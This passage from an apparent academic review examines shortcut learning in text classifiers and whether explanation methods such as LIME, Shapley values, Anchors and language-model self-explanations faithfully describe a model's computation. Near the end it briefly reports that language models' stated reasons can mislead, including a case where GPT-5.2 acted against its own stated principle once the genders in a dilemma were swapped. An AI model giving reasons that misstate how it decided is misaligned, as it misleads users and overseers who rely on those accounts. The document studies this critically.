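One crude clue was the agency's name, which was in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The two classes also shared no topic labels, so a classifier given only the topic label made no mistakes. About 19% of the test articles were also in the training set word for word. Yet removing the agency's name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles lowered the F1 score of a logistic regression only from 0.994 to 0.981. The remaining difference was in house style, and it was spread over so many words that the score was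 still 0.926 after the 1,000 words with the largest weights were deleted.

The next tests used articles that differed from the training articles. In one, the classifiers trained on older articles and labelled newer ones. In another, they trained on genuine articles about politics and labelled genuine world news, and the fake articles used for training and testing also came from different sections of the collection. The table gives F1 scores for the best word-count classifier and for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

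| Test articles | Word counts | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the collection | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Newer articles | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| New topics | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| New topics, with the original share of fake articles | 0.943 | 0.689 |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the first. Only 12% of the new-topic articles were fake, compared with 46% of the random sample, and that difference alone lowers F1. DistilBERT still did far worse than the word-count classifier. It labelled roughly 77% of the genuine articles on the new topics fake, and its average over five training runs was just as bad. The threshold was partly to blame, since the best possible one would have raised its score from 0.259 to 0.802. But choosing that threshold would have required labelled articles on the new topics.

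The DistilBERT version that scored 0.259 had scored 0.9995 on held-out articles about the training topics, so its developers would have had no warning. By the usual standard, it was also the better of the two classifiers. Verma's explanation is that no publisher in the collection supplied both true and false articles, so training can't favour a classifier that judges truth over one that judges style. A more powerful network then learns the style more exactly.

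Verma also tried the classifiers on LIAR, a set of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. They scored 0.54 to 0.57 at ranking false statements above true ones, where 0.5 is guessing, and all of them were less accurate than a rule that labels everything true. This result is harder to interpret because the statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, and the wording of one sentence may give no sign of whether it is true.

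### Whether larger models have reduced the problem

Prompted language models do better than BERT on HANS, though not always on MNLI. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, prompted three such models without training examples. They also built two harder test sets, in which each pair of sentences has three or five features that bias a model toward answering "entailment". The features are a short hypothesis, many shared words, similar meaning, a word such as "might", and "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

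| Model | Weights (billions) | MNLI | HANS | Three features | Five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 49.6 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 82.6 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3 | 235 | 86.3 | 76.2 | 68.6 | 53.2 |

Letting a model reason before it answers can help a lot with three features, raising GPT-5.1's score from 70.7% to 87.9%. With five features, reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 55.8% to 57.1%, and that of Claude Opus 4.7, the best model tested, only from 61.1% to 63.4%.

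Some of the answers marked wrong on the five-feature set are debatable. In one example, the premise is about a constable called Alex and the hypothesis is about what "he" did. Sun and colleagues count "neutral" as correct because Alex might be a woman, but many readers would take "he" to mean Alex. A third of the set is labeled "neutral", so a model that always read "he" this way and made no other mistakes would score only 67%. This reading can't explain all the mistakes, because the models also did worse on contradictions than on entailments, and the premises there also contain "he".

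Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, took the opposite approach and deleted words that a reader would need. They removed every noun from the test examples and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy on changed text − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

RoBERTa, for example, fell from 87.8% to about 73% on MNLI. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept 72% of its advantage over chance (R = 72). The models that answered without reasoning first all kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong classifiers and so left fewer clues. Size made little difference. The 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of the language model OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70% on MNLI.

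The language models' pretraining data might have included the MNLI examples, so the models could have recognised them even without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore made new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. They had language models write 168 hypotheses in the style of MNLI and 148 without its best-known clues. When they removed the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style examples (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). They then removed everything except nouns and verbs, including clues such as "not" and "never". The seven models tested this way kept less of their advantage on the MNLI-style examples (42–59%) than on the others (62–74%). Memory can't explain this, because the new examples could not have been in any model's training data. However, the sets are small, and for most examples only one volunteer checked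 the label.

With the text intact, the same models correctly classified 93–98% of the examples without clues, so they can evidently do the inference when there is no shortcut. A high MNLI score could therefore come from a model that compares the sentences or from one that mostly picks up clues, and a buyer who sees only the score can't tell which.

Sometimes a model can answer without the text because it has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passage from yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and the models kept 64–89% of their advantage over guessing. Clues in the wording did not explain this, since a classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer. A company that used such questions to test whether a model reads new reports correctly would get a misleadingly high score.

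Larger models are thus less easily misled by shared words than BERT was, but an ordinary test score is no better a guide to how they get their answers.

### Groups that an average hides

Hatherley's objection that overall reliability can hide a badly served group has some experimental support. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to recognise toxic comments on CivilComments-WILDS, a benchmark that records whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as a religion or a gender. BERT classified 92.6% of all comments correctly. When they measured accuracy separately for the toxic and the harmless comments mentioning each identity, 16 groups in all, it was only 59.0% in the worst group.

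RoBERTa did slightly worse than BERT here, with 55.7% in its worst group, although it had done much better on HANS. Stronger pretraining seems to have weakened the shortcut that HANS tests but not the link between identity words and toxicity.

Retraining BERT's last layer on a more balanced selection of comments raised accuracy on the worst group to 71.8% but lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points. Repairs can also reduce one kind of mistake while increasing another. With a different method, balancing by patterns that included identity words, rather than by insults, led the classifier to wrongly flag fewer harmless comments about each of the eight identities but miss more toxic ones.

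These were research classifiers, not moderation systems in use, so the figures don't measure how often platforms make such mistakes. The benchmark could expose this weakness only because somebody had already marked the identities in the comments, so a developer has to choose the groups before measuring them.

### The asthma pattern

The best-known case of a test score hiding a fault comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The aim, according to slides by Caruana (2017), was to treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics and admit high-risk ones to hospital. One method learned readable rules from the records. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) reports that these rules linked asthma with a lower risk of death because patients with asthma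 had received intensive care.

Neural networks trained on the same records were more accurate than the rules. But they had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could inspect them to check for it or to find similar patterns. Caruana says in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that such patterns had kept complex models from being used.

Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to pneumonia in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using a generalised additive model, which adds up separate contributions from each fact about the patient and from some pairs of facts. A doctor can look at each contribution and remove any that is unsafe. The asthma pattern was easy to see in this model, which was as accurate as the best of the old networks, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. *Interpretable machine learning*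 (2019) gives the number of patients as 14,199 and notes that those with asthma would have had lower priority for a hospital bed if nobody had read the model.

Testing the model on more patients would not have exposed the danger, because they too would have received intensive care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out that the model was highly accurate on the test set but would probably have badly underestimated the risk for a patient with asthma who had not yet been treated.

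The pneumonia case is weaker evidence for reading networks than people sometimes suppose, because someone found the problem by reading a simpler model instead of the network. The simpler model gave a reason to distrust anything trained on the same records, but its reader also had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A harmful pattern that looked medically sensible might have gone unnoticed in either model.

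### How far tests can find unknown faults

A defender of computational reliabilism can reply that researchers found nearly all of these faults by testing. Gururangan and colleagues hid the premise, McCoy and colleagues wrote misleading sentences, and Verma changed the topics. None of them had to interpret a network's weights. Someone could also have exposed the asthma pattern by changing "asthma" from yes to no in each record and checking whether the network's risk estimate went up.

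This is a good reply when somebody already suspects a particular fault. McCoy and colleagues built HANS because they had a particular rule in mind, and the test on pneumonia records requires somebody to think of asthma. A developer could instead change every entry in turn, which is practical for a short medical record but much harder for text, where a word's effect depends on the words around it. Somebody would then have to look through the effects and decide which were wrong, which makes the testing a way of reading the classifier.

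Data from a new source can reveal a fault nobody has identified, but only if the shortcut fails on the new data. In Verma's test on newer articles, the shortcut still worked because the publishers had kept their house styles. A developer who had only split the collection by date, as researchers often recommend to make a test more realistic, would have concluded that the fake news detector was sound.

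Ravuru and Srivastava tried to automate the suspicion itself. Their method, UNMASK, has three main steps:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a condition that a program can check.
2. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier relied on the pattern.

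On MNLI, the method rediscovered the word-overlap and negation shortcuts. Of the ten patterns the method selected, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by about ten, yet neither network relied on it, so an audit of the data alone would have wrongly flagged it as a shortcut the networks used. On the toxicity benchmark, the patterns picked out six of the eight identities, all but "male" and "female", without any information about which comments mentioned them. A simpler search for single words that indicate the label found only insults.

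The method can find faults that its users haven't thought of, which answers part of the objection. But it finds only patterns that a short condition can describe. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among the things it can't detect, and the fake news detector's shortcut was a style spread over more than a thousand words.

The fault in Verma's word-count classifier was obvious from its weights. The largest weights for genuine news were on agency conventions such as "said" and the names of weekdays, while those for fake news included "video", "featured" and "getty", which came from the captions of web pictures. These words reflect house style and have little to do with truth. The weights didn't show how much of the score depended on them, so Verma had to delete words and test again to find out. A neural network has no such list of word weights, so an explanation would have to provide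 one that is faithful to the network's computation.

A reliabilist can also keep testing a classifier after it goes into use, which can catch faults that nobody foresaw. This works for spam filters, whose mistakes do little harm and get noticed. But an employer rarely learns that a rejected applicant would have done the job well, and a hospital that sent its asthma patients home would have learned of its mistake only after patients died.

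## Whether explanations describe the computation and help people

A program can estimate which words affect a neural network's output by running the network on many altered copies of a text. If such an explanation is accurate and people can use it, it could make up for their inability to read the network. Researchers have tested both the accuracy and the usefulness of these explanations, with mixed results.

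### Scores for words

An attribution gives each word in a text a score for its share in the prediction. LIME, one of the best-known methods, fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around a single text. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, describe the steps:

1. A program makes about 1,000 copies of the text and deletes a random selection of words from each.
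2. The classifier processes every copy.
3. The program fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Copies that are closer to the original text count for more.
4. The weights of the linear model are the words' scores.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to a text, a program starts with no words, adds them one at a time and records how much each changes the classifier's score. It does this for every possible order and averages the changes for each word. A text with 20 different words has about a million versions to score, so in practice programs use a random sample.

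The words in "not bad" can be added in only two orders. Networks A and B both score "not bad" at 0.5 and each word alone at −0.5, but the empty text scores −0.5 in network A and 0.5 in network B. The table shows how much adding each word changes the score.

| Order | "not" in A | "bad" in A | "not" in B | "bad" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| "bad", then "not" | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
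| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

"Not" and "bad" both get zero in network B, even though they are the only words it uses and deleting either one changes the label to negative. Someone who saw only these values would think that B ignores both words.

The arithmetic is correct. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the text's score and the empty text's score, which is zero in network B. But each value combines a word's separate effect with half of the two words' joint effect. In B, each word alone lowers the score by 1, and the joint effect is 2, so each word gets −1 + 1 = 0. In A, the separate effects are zero and the joint effect is 1, so each word gets 0.5. Readers can't recover both effects from one number per word. A program could report joint effects separately, but a text with 200 different words has 19,900 pairs, and larger groups can matter too.

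LIME has the same limitation. If it used the four versions of "not bad" equally often and gave them equal weight, its scores would equal the Shapley values.

A simpler method, occlusion, deletes one word at a time and measures the change in the output. It gives "not" and "bad" a score of 1 each in both networks, so it shows that B needs both words. But it fails when words duplicate each other. If a review contains "excellent" and "superb" and either is enough for a positive label, deleting one leaves the label unchanged, and occlusion may give both words a score of zero.

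Attributions can still reveal things that a label doesn't. For the one-word review "good", the Shapley value of "good" is 1 in network A and 0 in network B, which correctly shows that B ignores the word.

### Rationales, rules and written reasons

A rationale is a piece of the text, or a short written reason, given as the reason for a label. The easiest way to extract one is to take the words with the highest attribution scores. Developers can also build a classifier in two parts, where the first selects words and the second chooses the label from those words alone. The label then can't depend directly on anything outside the rationale. But the first part could still encode the label in its choice of words, for example by selecting "the" from every review it classifies as positive and "a" from every other review.

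A method called Anchors looks for the shortest set of words that is enough to keep the label. For each candidate set, it makes copies of the text in which each word outside the set has a 50% chance of being replaced by a placeholder. It accepts the set if the label stays the same in at least 95% of the copies. Accepted sets are estimated versions of the sufficient reasons that Barceló and colleagues studied. For "not bad", Anchors would pick both words in either network, because replacing either one changes the label.

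Other methods fit rules to a network's outputs to try to describe its behaviour on all texts. Sushil and colleagues did this for a network that sorted newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units and used 30,346 word features.

1. For each post, they calculated how a slight increase in each word's value would change the network's score for the label it had chosen. They recorded 1 if the score would rise, −1 if it would fall and 0 if the word was absent.
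2. They kept the 1,000 most informative words.
3. A standard rule-learning algorithm built a separate set of rules for each label. It added conditions to a rule, then removed those that didn't help on posts it had set aside.

The rules matched the network's labels with an average F-score of 0.80. On average, the network gave the same label to 95% of the posts that the rules assigned to a class, but the rules identified only 69% of the posts that the network put in each class, and only 61% for cryptography. Sushil and colleagues ran the algorithm with 50 random seeds and many settings and reported the rules with the highest F-score, so 0.80 is probably optimistic.

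These rules lack some advantages of a handwritten rule list. One rule for electronics has nine conditions, eight of which require words such as "people", "key" and "medication" to be absent. The 1s and −1s come from the network's calculations for each post, so nobody can apply the rules exactly to a new post without first running the network.

Users can ask a language model to reason step by step before it gives a label or to justify the label afterward. The reasons it writes are easy to read and can mention ideas that no single word expresses, but the model generates them the same way as any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this process gives the model no access to information about how it reached its prediction, so its reasons are unlikely to come from introspection. Asking for a reason can also make the predictions worse, which makes it harder to test whether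 the reason fits the original prediction.

### Tests that delete words

The usual way to check whether a rationale is faithful, and not just plausible, is to delete words and run the classifier again. Researchers use two measures, in which p is the probability that the classifier gives to its original label:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the rationale)
sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(rationale alone)

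A good rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the classifier's confidence in the label. Its sufficiency value should be close to zero, because the rationale alone should support the label almost as well as the whole text.

These tests can also mislead when a prediction depends on a combination of words. Network B gives "not bad" a 62% probability of being positive. If the rationale is "not" and "bad", removing it leaves the empty text, which also has a 62% probability, so comprehensiveness is zero. If the rationale is only "bad", removing it leaves "not", which has a 38% probability, so comprehensiveness is 0.24. The incomplete rationale scores better on comprehensiveness, although the complete one scores better on sufficiency.

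In longer texts, deleting words also produces texts unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's output may change partly because the sentences are broken. Schlegel and colleagues add that both measures can keep fluctuating during training after accuracy has settled, and that rationales marked by people don't always score well on them.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, used a more gradual version of this test. They masked the highest-scoring 10% of the words, then 20%, and so on, and measured how much the classifier's performance fell. They also measured how well the scores matched words that people had marked, and whether similar computations received similar explanations. They tested three types of network, including BERT, on natural language inference, film reviews and tweet sentiment.

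Gradient-based methods did best overall. They use backpropagation to calculate how much the output would change if a word's vector changed slightly. This gives a list of numbers for each word, and the results depend heavily on how the program turns that list into a single score. On the inference task with BERT, one method averaged 0.796 over all the measures when the program treated the list as a vector and took its length, but only 0.364 when it took the average of the numbers. Random scores got 0.201. On film reviews, random scores got 0.517, which was better than both Shapley values (0.481) and occlusion (0.323).

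Explanations that did well on the deletion test didn't necessarily match the words people had marked, and vice versa. A developer who chooses a method because its highlights look sensible may therefore choose one that describes the classifier badly.

### Explanations that disagree

Nobody knows the true explanation of a large network's label, so Lopardo and Garreau compared LIME and Anchors on classifiers simple enough to read. One of them labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave weight to all three and the most to "good". Anchors returned only "good", because that word alone is enough for a positive label. It also returned only "good" for a classifier that checks for no other word, so its output did not distinguish the two classifiers.

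Anchors also behaved strangely with repeated words. Another classifier labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!", Anchors often named both words, but with one more "very" it named only "good". This happened because Anchors replaces each occurrence independently. With four occurrences, at least one remains in 15 of 16 copies on average, or 93.75%, which is just below the 95% limit. With five, at least one remains in 31 of 32, or 96.9%.

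Linear classifiers allow a more exact check, because researchers know each word's true contribution. Lopardo and Garreau compared the words each method selected with the words that truly contributed most, measuring overlap as the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either. On three collections of reviews, LIME's average overlap was 0.94 to 0.96. Anchors had 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB. LIME had an advantage because it fits a linear model and the classifier was linear. Anchors also looks for words that are enough for the label rather than those that contribute most. A user who sees only a few highlighted words may not know which of these two things they show.

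Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested attributions on real encoders in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They trained two copies of each classifier that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers above the pretrained encoder. The copies gave most texts the same label, and for those texts the researchers compared the 25% of tokens with the highest attribution scores. They then made the same comparison between a trained classifier and one whose upper layers were still random. The table gives the average percentage overlap across four encoders and four data sets.

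| Method | Two trained copies | Trained and random upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| Smoothed gradient | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Shapley values | 65 | 29 |

The gradient methods gave much the same explanations whether the upper layers were trained or random, so those explanations can't reveal much about what the layers learned. Only Shapley values clearly differed between the trained and random classifiers. The similarity is weaker evidence against the gradient methods than it might seem, because the "untrained" classifier still had its pretrained encoder, which may already give words such as "wonderful" a distinctive vector.

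Differences between the explanations for trained copies of a classifier are harder to interpret, because two classifiers can agree on most labels for different reasons, as networks A and B do. A faithful method should then give them different explanations, although Zafar and colleagues expected equivalent classifiers to get the same one. Even if the explanations are faithful, a rejected applicant would get a reason that depends partly on the random numbers used in training.

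Zafar and colleagues also counted how many tokens they had to remove, starting with the highest-scoring, before the label changed. For BERT on IMDB reviews, they had to remove 10% of the tokens when ranking them by Shapley values, 46% when ranking them by plain gradients and 58% when removing them in random order. This conflicts with the ranking by Atanasova and colleagues, who found gradient methods more faithful than Shapley values. The two studies used different networks, settings and measures of the effect of deletions, so a developer can't simply look up the most faithful method.

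### Predicting the next answer

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with deletion by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the classifier will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for reasons written by 18 language models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short descriptions of people, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Other language models then saw one description and its answer, and had to predict the answer for a similar description that differed in at most two facts. They made the prediction with and without the first model's reason. The researchers calculated

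gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Every model's reasons helped, removing 11% to 37% of the mistakes and raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the reasons have removed a third of the mistakes.

To test whether a model's own reasons help more than other sensible reasons, Mayne and colleagues replaced each reason with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own reasons helped only slightly more. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own reasons and 31.7% with another model's; for Gemma 3, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Across the five families tested, 88–95% of the gain remained when another model wrote the reason. A model's own reasons thus seem to contain a little information about its decisions that another model's reasons lack,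 but most of the benefit doesn't depend on that information. The tool by Kanatov and colleagues, in which one model justifies another's label, might therefore help people predict labels even without access to how the first model chose them.

Between 5% and 15% of the reasons were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, giving the reason that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although its stated principle implied that it would drive on again.

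Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared attributions with written reasons on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Naming the most important word changed a language model's accuracy at predicting the next answer by between −1.1 and 0.6 points. Quoting the most important sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, and step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. Justifications that the model wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points. One model's reasoning also helped a great deal in predicting other models' answers, so much of the benefit came from information about the passage. The study used reading questions rather than classification, but the result for single words gives some reason to doubt explanations that consist of highlighted words.

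Tools that read a network's activations have not done better on this kind of test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour by language models and found its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 tries when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A second model then predicted which edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of three activation-reading tools, including sparse autoencoders, than with the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the concept the edit targeted and the behaviour, but rarely the causal link between them. One tool's outputs described that link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

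*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training language models on one-word explanations made their explanations more faithful, with some evidence of improvement on classification tasks outside the training. However, an attribution method supplied the "correct" explanations for this training, so the models may also have learned its errors. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared language models' explanations of text labels with the evidence used by linear classifiers, and found systematic differences between explanations of correct and incorrect labels. These differences might help to flag mistakes, but they don't show that the explanations are faithful, because the evidence comes from a different classifier.

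### Experiments with people

Most of these studies used language models instead of people to make the predictions, and the models are poor substitutes. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave people and language models the same yes-or-no prediction tasks, and their answers matched only about 60% of the time.

The most recent studies with people examine what they want from explanations and how they interpret them. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) asked people about explanations for a classifier that detects fake reviews. The vast majority rated highlighted words negatively and preferred reasons written in sentences. One participant wanted a note beside the highlights explaining why they were relevant. This finding is about plausibility, since people can prefer a written reason that has little to do with the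 computation.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) found that people often draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. An attribution describes one prediction, but people may treat it as a general rule. If the word "refund" counted towards "urgent" in one message, for instance, someone might assume that it always does. The same assumption about "not" would be wrong in network A. In interviews, later giving people the right kind of explanation for their question did not reliably correct the conclusions they had drawn from the first one.

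Hong and Roth tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation. Across 700 follow-up questions, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions, which may be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

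The volunteers' comments help explain this. Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the next question, and badly when the next question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a convincing detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that the model would judge police officers to be dangerous.

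People may also not read explanations closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), 87% of the participants who were shown an attention test hidden inside the AI's explanations failed it, though the researchers later decided they had hidden it too well. The result suggests that a careful warning in the middle of an explanation may go unread. It doesn't mean that 87% ignored the explanations, because participants who only glanced at them still tried to do the task properly and often succeeded.

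*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which explanations helped people. In a 2024 study by Senoner and co-authors, radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays with the help of an AI system. Their accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when the system also highlighted the areas that had influenced it, and they were more likely to follow it when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, explanations made people better at predicting how a change to the input would affect the output. The paper gives no sample sizes for either study.

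They also report contrary findings. In a 2023 study by Vered and co-authors, explanations did not reduce people's tendency to defer to an automated system, and sometimes increased it. In a 2021 study by Jesus and co-authors, people and AI together sometimes did worse with explanations than without them. Eiband and co-authors found in 2019 that explanations giving no information about the recommendation could produce about as much trust as real ones, so trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation works.

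The evidence is also mixed on whether explanations reveal shortcuts. In the experiments that Schlegel and colleagues cite, explanations helped people notice them, but Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Adebayo and co-authors which found that explanations may fail to reveal them. Whether an explanation helps may depend on what a person already suspects. In a list of important words, the name of a news agency is easier to notice than a house style spread over a thousand ordinary words.

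### When an approximate explanation is useful

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring argue in the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal, that explanations don't have to reproduce a system's computation to be useful. They accept Rudin's point that these explanations are approximations, but reply that the reasons human experts give are approximations too. They add that scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. They judge an explanation by whether it gives people a functional understanding of the system, such as the ability to predict how its output would change, and whether people make better decisions with it. Hatherley had earlier defended readable models in medicine with Sparrow and Howard.

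The comparison with science is only partly convincing. Scientists usually know where a simplified model stops working. An engineer knows that ignoring air resistance is reasonable for a dropped stone but not for a feather. The two zeros for "not" and "bad" in network B come with no information about their limits. A developer could measure how well LIME's linear model fits the altered copies and show users the result, but a good fit near one text would be little evidence of how the network treats other texts.

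The defence works best when a person can check the explanation against something other than the classifier. A radiologist can look at the highlighted part of an X-ray and judge whether it contains a lesion. A moderator can read the highlighted sentence in a long post and decide whether it is a threat. If it is, the moderator has a good reason to remove the post, even if the classifier flagged it for another reason. The main risk is that the moderator reads only the highlighted part and misses a later sentence showing that the threat was a quotation.

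Explanations can also help developers who use them to find possible faults and then test for those faults. If an attribution suggests that a fake news detector relies on the names of weekdays, a developer can remove those names and see whether the labels change. A wrong suggestion then wastes some time but does little harm. *Position*, a defence of post hoc explanation in scientific research, similarly holds that interpreting an opaque model can produce knowledge if researchers validate the interpretation empirically. But developers can't use an attribution to rule out a fault, because a low score for a word does not prove that the classifier ignores it.

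Approximate explanations are a more serious problem when someone wants to know why a classifier rejected their application, because a false reason could lead them to spend months correcting the wrong thing. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining explanations with information about how developers designed and tested the system. This information helps people judge whether to trust the system in general, but it doesn't correct a false reason in a particular case. An organisation could instead report how the result changes when it alters a fact in the application, although this would cover only the changes it tried.

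Explanations are least reliable as a guide to how much to trust a label. The radiologists used them well, but they were experts who could judge the X-rays themselves. Hong and Roth's volunteers had no comparable way to check GPT-4's next answer, and they became more confident with almost no improvement in accuracy. Few studies establish whether explanations help people who use text classifiers in practice. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) note in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that researchers in this field rarely test explanations in the setting where people will use them, because such tests take a long time and apply to only one use.
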